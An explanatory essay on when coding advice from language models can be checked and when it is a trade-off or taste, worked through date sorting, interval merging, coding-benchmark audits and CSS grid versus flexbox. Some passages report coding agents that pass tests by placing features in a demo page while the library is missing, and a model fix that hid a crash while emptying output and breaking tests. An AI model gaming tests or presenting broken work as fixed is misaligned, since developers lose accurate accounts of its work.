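# When coding answers from language models can be checked, and when they are design choices or matters of taste

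## What it means for a coding answer to be right, and to rely on it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text. Software developers use these models to write code and to get advice on how to write it. Some of the advice is clearly right or wrong, but some is closer to a colleague's preference. The wording of an answer seldom shows which kind it is.

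A developer might ask a model to "sort these dates", or ask it "grid or flexbox for this page?" Grid and flexbox are two methods in CSS, the language that tells a browser how to lay out a web page. Flexbox places items along a line, grid places them in rows and columns, and either works for many pages.

The date-sorting answer is wrong if it produces a list that is out of order. For example, if the model's code compares the dates as text, it puts 2026-10-01 ahead of 2026-9-30, because the character 1 comes before the character 9. Anyone who checks a calendar can see the mistake. In a correct result, no date is earlier than the one before it, and the list holds exactly the dates that went in. A few lines of code can check both conditions.

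The answer about the page is harder to check. If the model recommends flexbox and the columns come out ragged, that counts against the code. But if the developer builds the page both ways, and both versions match the designer's drawing in every browser the customers use, looking at the finished page wouldn't show that "flexbox" was the wrong answer. The developer may still prefer one version, perhaps for good reasons.

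### Two questions, five kinds

Whether a coding question has a right answer is separate from whether anyone can check that answer now with reasonable effort. If a developer asks whether a design will be easy to change in two years, the answer will turn out to be true or false, but nobody can find out today. If the developer has already built a page both ways and is choosing between them on taste, there is no further fact to discover that would make one choice right.

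When a right answer exists, it is either checkable or slow to check, depending on how much work checking takes. When the request as it stands has no right answer, it matters whether the developer left out a fact or a goal. If nothing is missing, the facts and goals either favor different answers or have no bearing on the choice.

| Kind | What settles it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | An agreed procedure, such as a test, a proof or a measurement | "Return these dates, earliest first." |
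| Slow-to-check answer | Evidence that arrives later or at great cost | "Will this design make it easy to add a second currency in two years?" |
| Underspecified question | A missing fact or goal, after which there is a right answer | "Put 03/04/2026 and 01/05/2026 in order." |
| Trade-off | Someone's decision about what matters more | "Fetch exchange rates for every visitor, or keep each rate for an hour?" |
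| Matter of taste | Preference or custom | "Single or double quotation marks around text in Python?" |

The correct order of the two dates in the table depends on their format. A British reader takes them as 3 April and 1 May, while an American takes them as March 4 and January 5, which reverses the order. The developer can settle the question by stating the format. The exchange rates pose a different kind of question. Fetching them every time keeps the prices current, storing them makes the pages faster, and two sensible people who agree on every measurement can still choose differently. The line between the two kinds is not sharp, since a manager who says speed comes first has also supplied a goal. A rough test is whether the person asking already has the missing information and forgot to mention it, or would still have to decide.

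Specifications and conventions change what kind of question a developer has. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, against which people can judge its behaviour. "Earliest first, day before month, keep duplicates" is a small one. A convention is a choice that a team has fixed by agreement. Python treats single and double quotation marks alike, so the choice between them is almost purely a matter of taste. Once a team has agreed on double quotation marks, though, a program can flag any single quotation marks as errors. This check shows whether the code follows the agreement, not whether double quotation marks were the better choice.

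Most coding requests combine parts that can be checked with design choices and matters of taste. For the request "Make a page that lists our upcoming events", a test can check the date order once someone has specified the format. Whether to load all the events at once, which makes them easy to search, or twenty at a time, which displays the page sooner, is a design trade-off. Variable names are a matter of taste, and the merits of the code's structure will become clear when the next developer has to change it. The model returns all of this as one block of code, which the developer accepts or rejects.

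For this reason, sorting whole fields of activity by how easy they are to check does not work. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, tries something similar, counting a task as easy to verify when checking takes less work than solving. Yang puts coding in this group because anyone can compile the program and run it. Translation is hard to verify by the same measure, because verifying a translated paragraph requires translating it. The scheme leaves out tasks with only subjective standards, such as judging a poem. This is fair for the dates and for much other code, and Yang adds that tests can verify larger systems only "to an extent". But running the program does not settle whether to use grid or flexbox, which is also a coding question.

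Advice is often a comparison, which is part of what makes it hard to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that tells a person there is a path through a maze and draws it. Finding a path may take an exhaustive search, but following the drawn one takes effort proportional only to its length, so the person can easily catch a mistake. If the line runs through a wall, that path fails, but another may exist. If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit hardly helps, and Fok and Weld conjecture that the person would need to see the shortest paths to all three. Similarly, a developer can run the code to see that flexbox works, but to learn that it works better than grid, somebody has to build the page with grid too and say what "better" means.

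### Older versions of the distinction

Writers on planning and problem solving met this difficulty long before language models. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science deals with. They argued that a wicked problem has no definitive description, that its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and that a society whose members want different things has no undisputed public good to grade them by. A stylesheet has much lower stakes, since a team can rewrite it next week, but the same account explains why more facts may fail to produce a verdict. In the exchange rates example, the accountant and the impatient customer want different things from the same page.

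Simon (1973), writing from artificial intelligence in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, thought the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems was vague. His list of features of a well structured problem begins with a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it, and ends with the requirement that all this take only a practical amount of computation. These are nearly the two questions above, and Simon's discussion of chess shows why they need separate treatment. "Best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but in practice a chess program has to use an approximate score instead, and the move with the highest score can be much worse than the one that wins.

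Simon's main example of an ill structured problem is an architect designing a house. At first there is no definite test for a good design. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, and more requirements come up along the way. When the architect reaches the heating, memory and handbooks provide an indoor target of 70 degrees, an outdoor minimum of −5 and a figure for heat loss through the walls, so that part of the work is well structured. The task as a whole is still ill structured. Simon suggests it is only a slight exaggeration to say that all problems start out ill structured and that people formalise some of them for a problem solver.

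On that view, people make a specification in the course of the work, and a coding answer is checkable partly thanks to whoever wrote the question. This seems right for underspecified questions, but it gives less assurance about the whole program, because Simon also points out that a later step can undo an earlier solution without anyone noticing. Preparation doesn't remove conflicts either. In an account of warship design that Simon quotes, some fourteen departments settle the details, and where their requirements overlap they meet to agree on the compromises that will least impair the ship. Each department can check its own part, but people still have to decide on the compromise between guns and engines.

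For matters of taste, the nearest older idea is faultless disagreement, which comes from philosophy. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) defines it as a case where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, Felicity thinks the reverse, and both have looked long enough at the pictures. Most people find this possible, yet a short argument seems to rule it out. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he is not, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made one. Kölbel responds by making truth relative to a perspective, so that people are mistaken only when they believe something untrue from their own perspective. Correct believers still have to agree on some subjects, such as the number of chairs in a room, but not on whether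 chocolate ice cream is delicious.

Iacona (2008), in *Faultless or Disagreement*, objects that no dispute can be both faultless and a disagreement. Suppose two connoisseurs taste a Barolo and a Barbaresco, each €100 a bottle, and differ over which is better. They soon drop the subject because each was only reporting a preference, so neither is at fault and they don't disagree. A friend then brings a €0.99 wine and says the Barolo is no better. The connoisseurs argue with him because they think they have reasons on their side, and in this disagreement someone is wrong. The word "better" expressed a personal preference in the first conversation and a general claim in the second.

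Iacona's point is useful for code, whether or not it works against relativism about truth. A developer who calls flexbox better may mean "I like writing it", which leaves nothing to check. Or the developer may mean that the team will make fewer mistakes with it, which is slow to check and may be false. Even then, two people can disagree without either being careless. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends the view that in some apparently faultless disputes one side believes something false, though both have followed the rules for forming beliefs. Two engineers who disagree about how a design will age are often in this position because the evidence has not come in yet.

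### Trust, reliance and the missing right answer

Research on how people use automated advice distinguishes trust from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour. A developer relies on a model by pasting its function into the program, or by choosing flexbox because the model recommended it, regardless of how the developer feels about the model. People can therefore rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. People also sometimes turn down a particular piece of advice from an adviser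 they generally trust.

Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These terms fit the accidents that gave this research much of its urgency. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. We can call this over-reliance because the ship had a true position and the system's position was wrong.

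The vocabulary of appropriate reliance applies only when there is a correct answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and set out the possible cases in a table. The table scores the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision as 1 if correct and 0 if not. A researcher can fill in every entry for the sorted dates, but neither score applies to the page that works both ways. Raees and Papangelis note that the measures come mostly from classification tasks with a fixed true answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks.

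Fok and Weld propose a different standard, under which relying on an AI is appropriate when a person can expect it to do better than they would alone. This helps with answers that are slow to check, since a developer can go by a model's record instead of waiting two years to learn whether the answer was right. But they still take doing better to mean being more likely to have the correct answer, so their standard doesn't cover trade-offs or matters of taste.

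People still delegate work that has no single correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people seeking personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer, choose among AI advisers whose decisions and values match their own to different degrees. Teachers' use of AI is closer to coding. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. Nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, which have no correct version, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives. Those who would let a model mark work wanted it to have a rubric or marking criteria first. Farooq and colleagues conclude that teachers delegate work when an independent standard, such as a textbook or rubric, determines what is correct and they can check the result against it. A developer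 might check code against a specification in much the same way. The sample is small, and the teachers were describing their own habits. Some also departed from this pattern. Several government-school teachers didn't use AI for quizzes that had answer keys, because they expected pupils to look for signs of the teacher's effort.

A developer who follows a model's suggestion to use flexbox, with no specification or convention to settle the choice, has relied on the model. Over-reliance usually means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The suggestion here is neither correct nor incorrect, so neither term applies, whether the developer accepts it or refuses it. But a developer who accepts every layout, library and table design a model proposes, without ever looking at an alternative, could plausibly still be relying on it too much.

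## A function with a specification and tests

Answers to some coding requests are much easier to check than a page layout. A standard example is "Write a function that merges overlapping intervals," where an interval is the range between two numbers, such as a meeting from 1 o'clock to 3. Given [1,3], [2,5] and [8,9], the function should return [1,5] and [8,9], because the first two meetings overlap from 2 to 3 and the third overlaps neither.

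The usual method sorts the intervals by starting point and goes through them in order, keeping track of a current interval. If the next interval starts before the current one ends, the function extends the current one to whichever end is later. Otherwise it adds the current one to the result, and the next interval becomes the current one.

### Four ways to check it

The simplest check is an example test, which pairs one input with the output it should produce. Passing it shows that the function works on that input. Suppose the model's code always uses the newer interval's end instead of the later of the two ends. It turns [1,3] and [2,5] into [1,5], so it passes the example above. But it turns [1,10] and [2,5] into [1,5] too, which loses five hours. The developer would catch this only by thinking to test an interval that lies inside another.

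In a property-based test, the developer writes down conditions that every result must meet, and a tool generates hundreds of random inputs to look for one whose result breaks them. For this function, no two intervals in the result may overlap, and the result must cover every point that the input covers and no others. Without the condition on overlaps, a function that returned its input unchanged would pass. An empty list would pass if the result didn't have to cover the whole input, and [1,9] would pass for the example if the result could cover extra points.

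A developer can also compare the function with a slow version that is easy to trust. The slow version looks for any two intervals that overlap, replaces them with a single interval spanning both, and repeats until it finds no more. It would take far too long on a million intervals, but on short random lists the two versions should always agree. If the same misunderstanding went into both, they will agree on the wrong answer. Disagreements can also be false alarms. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which generated tests raised 16 disagreements over 257 repairs that people had labelled correct. Ten of the labels were mistaken, and the other six disagreements were false alarms, partly because some generated inputs broke the program's assumptions. For this function, an interval such as [5,2], which ends before it starts, could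 cause a false alarm.

A machine-checked proof covers every input, not only the ones used in these tests. The developer writes the conditions in a formal language, and a computer checks each step of an argument that the function meets them for any list of intervals, however long. Such a proof would rule out the bug with [1,10] and [2,5].

### When one interval ends where the next begins

The request doesn't specify whether [1,3] and [3,5] should merge. A program that merges two intervals when the second starts at or before the end of the first returns [1,5], while one that requires the second to start before the end of the first leaves them separate. Both programs pass all the example tests above. They also pass the property-based test if the developer wrote it to reject only overlaps longer than a single point, since [1,5] covers the same points as [1,3] and [3,5].

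AlgoMaster, a site that teaches programming problems, lists touching endpoints as a frequent source of bugs and distinguishes several kinds of interval. Closed intervals include both their endpoints, so [1,3] and [3,5] share the point 3. Open intervals include neither, so merging (1,3) and (3,5) into (1,5) would add the point 3, which was in neither. Even when the developer knows which kind the intervals are, the right result can depend on what it is for. A calendar that shows when a room is busy should probably have one block from 1 to 5, while a list of when one group hands over to the next needs two blocks. The question is underspecified, as defined earlier, and the developer can settle it by saying in one sentence whether touching intervals should merge.

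Practice problems usually specify whether intervals that touch count as overlapping. The description in Hello Interview's *Merge Intervals* counts [1,4] and [4,5] as overlapping. JuliaLang's *56. Merge Intervals* reproduces the version from the practice site LeetCode, which gives the rule in its second example. The instruction itself is only to merge all overlapping intervals, so a developer who pasted it into a prompt without the examples would leave the rule out.

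A proof doesn't help with this choice. A developer could prove that the first program meets a specification in which touching intervals overlap, and that the second meets one in which they don't. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes what they wanted.

The same difficulty can arise when the request is itself a program. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security company asked three leading models to translate a C function into Python. The function adds one to a number, and all three models produced the obvious translation. In Python the number can grow without limit, but C leaves open what happens when a number exceeds the largest value its type can hold. An exact translation would depend on what the original programmer expected in that case, which the code doesn't record.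 The engineer wants tools that can prove a model's changes preserve the intended behaviour. Such tools would be useful, but in this example someone would first have to specify that behaviour.

### What the audits of coding benchmarks found

Companies use large collections of tests to compare models, and similar tests to train them. SWE-bench, one of the best-known collections, consists of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands) gets a report and the project's code and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then grade the fix. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

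For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks, with three people reviewing each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, although one objection was enough to flag a task. OpenAI selected 500 tasks that had no serious flags and named the set SWE-bench Verified.

The screening missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. Wu and colleagues point out that OpenAI chose tasks its model had trouble with, so these percentages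 don't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, which would be about one in six of the benchmark's 500 even if all the others were sound.

One of the faulty tasks is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about the expected types of data. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. If an agent solves the problem with a function of any other name, the tests stop with an error before they check the tool's behaviour. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that repaired three.

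OpenAI recommended that other companies switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after auditing the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these under human supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). These totals combine tests that are too strict, tests that are too weak, and vague or misleading descriptions. The main fault was weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass in 9.4% of the benchmark by the engineers' count and 4.1% by the agents'. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI did not publish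 its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check them individually.

OpenAI explains that the tests are strict because project developers write them to validate a specific change. Someone who has just written `get_annotation` will naturally test it by calling it, which works within the project because colleagues can see the name in the code. But the same test can reject a correct solution written by someone who hasn't seen that code. In one task that OpenAI rejected in 2024, the test required the exact wording of a warning, which the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

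Benchmark designers can avoid much of this. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looked for tests that depend on unstated names, file locations or exact values. They affected a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks whose descriptions came from release notes or model-written summaries, but almost none where people had screened the tasks or written the tasks to match the tests.

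Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, define the problem by asking whether, if several competent developers each wrote a correct fix from the description alone, every fix would pass the tests. Two language models judged each task, and both answered no for 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. In one example, a date field in the web framework Django crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return the text "0-0-0", but stopping the crash would be enough to satisfy the bug report.

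Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, after which 61% of 2,186 previously rejected patches passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because looser tests also let more mistakes through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, 29% of the rejected patches passed, and most of those that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had missed a related case. They therefore treat 61% as an upper limit on the share of patches rejected by the strict tests that were correct.

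OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was likely to miss tests that are too weak, because it began with tasks the model often failed, and weak tests tend to produce passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added stronger tests to the same benchmark, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%. In one task, a program passes a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would fail if the password were a number. Added tests can also be too strict. Wu and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS team found new tests tied to the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

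A few tests are wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks from that benchmark, describes one for a feature that checks whether a value "is not one of" a list. The test expects "false" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but 3 is not in the list, so the answer should be "true".

### Would enough tests make all coding checkable?

Better tests would fix much of the problem with these benchmarks, though they may not make every coding answer checkable. When the specification determines the result, more tests catch more mistakes, and a proof can rule them out for every input. Tests can also record a developer's decision. Once the developer adds a test requiring [1,3] and [3,5] to become [1,5], any program that leaves them separate will fail.

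Some requirements that tests miss are also easy to check once someone thinks of them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a library, a package of code that other programs can call. In 11 runs the agents used 222 tests as they worked, and they passed 221 or 222 every time. But in seven of those runs, at least some of the tested features were in a demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused. One run produced no library. Ma and colleagues found this by reading the code and by disabling parts of the library to see whether any tests failed. Another team could add that second check to its tests.

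The objection fails when nobody knows what result to expect. As *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains, a test needs an input and a judgment about whether the output is correct, and a model that writes the judgment can get it wrong. Running more of the code doesn't supply that judgment. In one experiment in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a model told to exercise as many paths through the code as possible caught only 37% of the bugs. Its tests ran the error-handling code without checking that it met the specification. Coding agents often leave out strong checks in ordinary work too. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found such checks in 18% to 67% of new test files, depending on the agent.

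People can also have trouble judging whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the original developer's fix. The researchers judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. More tests might have revealed more differences, but someone would still have had to work out which behaviour the project needed.

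Code may need to be judged on more than its test results, even when everyone agrees on what those results should be. A review by the evaluation organisation METR found that project maintainers would refuse many patches that pass their tests. A team could also write a test that fails any page built with CSS grid. That would make the use of flexbox checkable as a convention, but it wouldn't show that flexbox was the better choice.

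### Relying on the function

The usual terms, over-reliance and under-reliance, fit the interval function well. A developer who accepts code that wrongly turns [1,10] and [2,5] into [1,5] has over-relied on the model. One more example test would have exposed the mistake. A developer who rejects a correct version has under-relied, sometimes because of a bad test. For example, a developer might test a working fix for the date field and reject it only because it doesn't return "0-0-0", even though nothing in the program needs that text.

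Whether merging touching intervals is an error depends on what the function is for. If the developer needs separate bookings but forgot to say so, a function that merges them is wrong for the job, and testing it on [1,3] and [3,5] would reveal the problem. Merging is not an error if the developer has no use in mind that depends on the difference.

Catching an error also depends on which check the person runs. Trail of Bits describes a developer whose copy of Vendetect, a tool for finding plagiarised code, kept crashing. The developer asked Claude for help, and it rewrote a complicated function central to the program. The crash disappeared, so the fix seemed to work. When the tool's author reviewed the change, he or she found that the output was empty and the project's existing tests were failing. The original function had been fine, and the crash came from two files whose names differed only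 in capitalisation, which the developer's computer treated as the same file.

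## CSS grid or flexbox

A web page's content is written in HTML, which labels each piece as a heading, a link, an image and so on. Each rule in a CSS stylesheet names part of the page and lists settings for it, such as a colour or a width. Grid and flexbox are settings for a container, a box with other boxes inside it, and they determine where the inner boxes go.

With flexbox, the browser keeps all the items on one line unless the developer allows wrapping, in which case it starts a new line when the next item doesn't fit. *Basic concepts of flexbox*, on the web developer reference site MDN, advises thinking of each line as a new container, because the browser shares out the spare room on each line separately.

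With grid, the developer defines columns, and the browser fills the cells from left to right and top to bottom. A column keeps the same width all the way down, so each item lines up with the ones above and below it. Developers can also combine grid and flexbox on one page, according to *CSS Grid Layout Module Level 2* (2023), a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the CSS standards.

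### Five links in a row

Suppose a site has a menu of five links, Home, About, Projects, Contact and Login, and the screen has plenty of room for them. The HTML puts the links inside an element called `nav`. In flexbox, the whole rule is:

```css
nav { display: flex; gap: 20px; }
```

This turns on flexbox and leaves 20 pixels between links. The grid version needs two more settings:

```css
nav { display: grid; grid-auto-flow: column;
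      justify-content: start; gap: 20px; }
```

Grid stacks the links one above another by default, so `grid-auto-flow: column` gives each link its own column. `justify-content: start` packs the columns together at the left instead of letting them spread across the page.

The two menus look the same. Each link is as wide as its text and sits 20 pixels from the next. Developers often check a page's appearance with a screenshot test, which compares a picture of the page with an approved one, pixel by pixel. Either menu would pass a test based on the other. The menus also match when the window is too narrow to fit them. Each link is a single word, and by default neither grid nor flexbox shrinks a link below the width of its longest word, so both menus run off the edge of the screen by the same amount.

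If the menu has to wrap on a phone, with every link keeping its own width, flexbox is the right choice and needs only the extra setting `flex-wrap: wrap`. Grid has no equivalent, because the browser can work out how many columns fit only when the developer gives them a definite size, and a column has the same width in every row. Without the wrapping requirement, the choice for this menu is almost purely a matter of taste.

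### Seven cards

Now suppose a shop displays seven products on cards, in a container 1,000 pixels wide. Each card must be at least 220 pixels wide, with 20 pixels between cards. A model could reasonably suggest this grid rule:

```css
.cards { display: grid; gap: 20px;
         grid-template-columns: repeat(auto-fill, minmax(220px, 1fr)); }
```

It tells the browser to make as many columns as will fit, none narrower than 220 pixels, and to divide any leftover space equally among them. The model could also suggest flexbox:

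```css
.cards { display: flex; flex-wrap: wrap; gap: 20px; }
.cards > * { flex: 1 1 220px; }
```

Here every card starts at 220 pixels and then takes an equal share of the room left on its line.

Both methods produce the same first row. Four cards and the three gaps between them take 4 × 220 + 3 × 20 = 940 pixels. A fifth card would bring the total to 1,180, so four fit. The remaining 60 pixels add 15 to each card, making it 235 pixels wide.

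Under grid, the other three cards go into the existing columns, so they are also 235 pixels wide and the end of the row stays empty. Under flexbox, the browser calculates the card widths again for the new line. Three cards and two gaps take 3 × 220 + 2 × 20 = 700 pixels, which leaves 300, so each card grows by 100 pixels to 320. The sixth card starts 340 pixels from the left edge, while the second card, which should be directly above it, starts at 255.

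If the columns must line up, this grid rule is right and this flexbox rule is wrong, so the choice is no longer a matter of taste and can be checked. A test can open the page in a browser, read the left edge of every card, and fail if a card in the second row doesn't start where one in the first row does. Developers routinely use browser tests, and *Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used them to grade models on 50 web projects.

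Flexbox can also meet the requirement if a developer sets every card to a fixed width of 235 pixels, which makes the columns line up. But in a container 1,100 pixels wide, the fixed cards would leave 100 pixels unused in every row, while the grid columns would widen to 260. MDN's *Relationship of grid layout to other layout methods* treats this kind of workaround as a sign that grid is probably the better choice. If the designer instead wants every row to fill the container, the flexbox rule passes and the grid rule fails, because the grid leaves 255 pixels empty after the seventh card.

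Whether anyone notices the difference depends on the number of cards:

| Cards | Grid rule | Flexbox rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Three of 235 pixels, then a space | Three of 320 |
| 7 | Four of 235, then three of 235 | Four of 235, then three of 320 |
| 8 | Two rows of four, all 235 | Two rows of four, all 235 |
| 9 | Two rows of four, then one of 235 | Two rows of four, then one of 1,000 |

With eight cards, the pages are identical, so if the designer's drawing shows eight products, both versions will pass a screenshot test based on it. Programs that treated touching intervals differently passed the example tests for the interval function in much the same way. Such a drawing also doesn't show what should happen to a last row that isn't full. If the designer has an answer in mind, the developer's question is underspecified, and one sentence from the designer settles it. Otherwise someone still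 has to decide, and people may well disagree about whether the stretched cards look better.

### Facts about browsers, words and reading order

Several other considerations are facts that a developer can look up or test, such as browser support, which was once decisive. When *Should I use Grid or Flexbox?* (Andrew, 2016) compared the two methods, grid worked only for people who had switched on an experimental browser setting. A public website that needed to look right for everyone couldn't depend on grid, whatever its layout.

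Grid and flexbox are both widely used, but browser support still matters for newer features such as `flex-wrap: balance`, which spreads items more evenly over the lines. *Flex wrap balance* illustrates the problem with a menu of six links whose last link wraps onto a line by itself. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, explained in its *Intent to Ship* that uneven lines often lead developers to avoid wrapping and let content overflow. *How to balance wrapping flex rows* (Hartherz, 2026) reported in July 2026 that only the latest versions of Chrome and Edge supported the setting. A site that needs balanced rows in every browser would have to use something else, such as grid.

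Even where it works, the new setting won't line up the seven cards. According to W3C's draft of the next flexbox specification, the browser keeps the usual number of lines and rearranges the items among them, so seven cards on two lines still have to split into four and three. Nine cards on three lines would line up, but only because nine divides evenly by three.

Long words affect the two card layouts differently. Suppose the second card contains a product code 300 pixels long with no spaces. A flexbox card won't normally shrink below its longest word, so the first four cards need 1,020 pixels and the fourth moves to the next row. The page then has three cards of 320 pixels above four of 235. Under the grid rule, the 220-pixel minimum replaces the automatic one, as W3C specifies, so the column stays at 235 pixels and the code extends across the gap to cover 45 pixels of the next card. The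 developer can fix either version, but would first have to test it with a long word.

Padding, the blank space inside a card's edges, can also change the result. By default, the browser adds padding to the 220 pixels in the flexbox rule. With 16 pixels on each side, each card starts out 252 pixels wide and only three fit in a row. With grid, the padding comes out of the column's width, so four still fit. Many stylesheets contain a setting that makes flexbox count padding as part of the 220 pixels, and a model given only the question has no way to determine whether this one does.

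Reading order is just as testable, but it gives no reason to prefer either method, because both let a developer rearrange items on the screen without changing their order in the HTML. Screen readers, which read pages aloud, normally follow the HTML order, and so does the Tab key, which moves between links. If a model's stylesheet displays Login first but the HTML has it last, a person using the keyboard will reach it last. A tester can discover this by pressing Tab.

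W3C's flexbox and grid specifications both prohibit using visual rearrangement as a substitute for putting the HTML in a sensible order. A difference between the visual order and the HTML order can still be acceptable, so someone has to judge whether the HTML order makes sense when read aloud. In W3C's example of a shop catalogue, the photograph appears above the product's name, but a screen reader reads the name first.

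### Which version will be easier to change?

Developers may also choose grid or flexbox because they expect it to make later changes easier. That expectation is slow to check, since nobody knows yet what the site will need, but the developer can try a likely change on both versions.

For example, the site's owner may want Login at the far right of the menu. In flexbox, one extra rule gives the link an automatic left margin, which takes up all the spare room on the line and pushes the link to the end. W3C gives almost the same example. In the grid version, that margin does nothing, because the link's column is no wider than the link. The developer could list the columns and give the last one the spare room, but would have to update the list when adding another link.

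Grid handles some other changes better. W3C describes a game whose screen has a title, statistics, a board, a score and controls. The stylesheet contains two text maps of these areas, one for portrait screens and one for landscape. To move the board, the developer edits the map without changing the HTML. Flexbox relies more on how the HTML nests boxes, so a similar change could require editing both the HTML and the stylesheet.

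Trials like these test only the changes that someone thought to try, so "Grid is easier to maintain" remains a prediction about the changes that will actually come. A team could test it by maintaining both versions of the menu for two years and recording the time each one took, but this would take far more work than rewriting a one-line rule.

The remaining differences are matters of preference. One developer likes the flexbox menu because the rule is shorter, and another uses grid everywhere because it is more familiar. A team can make either choice its convention, but without such a rule neither developer has made a mistake.

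### "Flexbox for one dimension, grid for two"

The usual advice is to use flexbox for one-dimensional layouts and grid for two-dimensional ones. Andrew gave an early version of this advice, and added that most of the flexbox problems people asked about came from trying to use it for two-dimensional layouts. The misaligned cards are an example. A developer who uses grid when rows and columns need to line up will avoid this problem.

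The advice is less helpful about how to count dimensions. Seven flexbox cards in two rows look two-dimensional, but flexbox is the right choice if each row should fill the container. The developer guide site web.dev describes flexbox as a method for one-dimensional content, but also calls it ideal for a sidebar that drops onto a new line when space is short. In MDN's clearer version, the choice depends on whether the layout needs to be controlled by row and column or only by one of them, which a designer can decide without knowing any CSS.

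The same page can be one-dimensional or two-dimensional, depending on how much of it the developer arranges with grid or flexbox. W3C's specifications for the two methods both use the example of a page with a header, a footer, and a main column between two side columns, and each describes this layout as easy to achieve with its own method. The grid version arranges the whole page in rows and columns. The flexbox version arranges only the three columns in the middle, and the header and footer stack above and below them as ordinary boxes.

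For the five links, the advice is to use flexbox. Following it does no harm, but a reviewer would be wrong to call the grid version incorrect. Grid may become more common for layouts like this, since the draft of W3C's *CSS Grid Layout Module Level 3* has a section on one-dimensional grid layout.

CSS IRL's *to grid or to flex* takes a similar view of another rule of thumb, which is to use grid when a developer would otherwise have to calculate widths in the stylesheet. Columns fixed at 200 pixels need no calculation, but the developer may still want grid to align them, and some flexbox layouts need calculations. Both rules seem useful as a first guess, provided the developer then checks what the page requires.

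### Answering the bare question

A developer who asks a model only "grid or flexbox?" hasn't said whether they are laying out links, cards or columns. "Use grid, because it's more modern and more powerful" would be a poor answer. Xu and colleagues also describe grid as more powerful than flexbox, and grid can do things flexbox can't, such as letting one item span several rows and columns. But a row of five links doesn't use those abilities, and the answer would be the same even if the developer needed links that wrap at their own widths.

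"It depends on your project, since both have their strengths" is true but no better, because the developer still doesn't know what to find out. "It depends on how complex the layout is" sounds more specific, but it leaves out how complex a layout has to be before grid is the better choice. An "it depends" answer is useful when it includes both a condition the developer can look up or decide and the method to use in each case.

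A good answer could be quite short:

For a single row of links, either works, and flexbox takes less code. For cards that wrap onto several rows, grid is better if the columns should line up, and flexbox is better if every row should fill the width. If you don't know yet which you want, grid is a good place to start, and you can test it with a last row that isn't full.

This answer leaves out reading order, which matters for the page but doesn't help the developer choose between the methods. It also includes a recommendation for a developer who has no preference, and a test that would show the difference between the methods.

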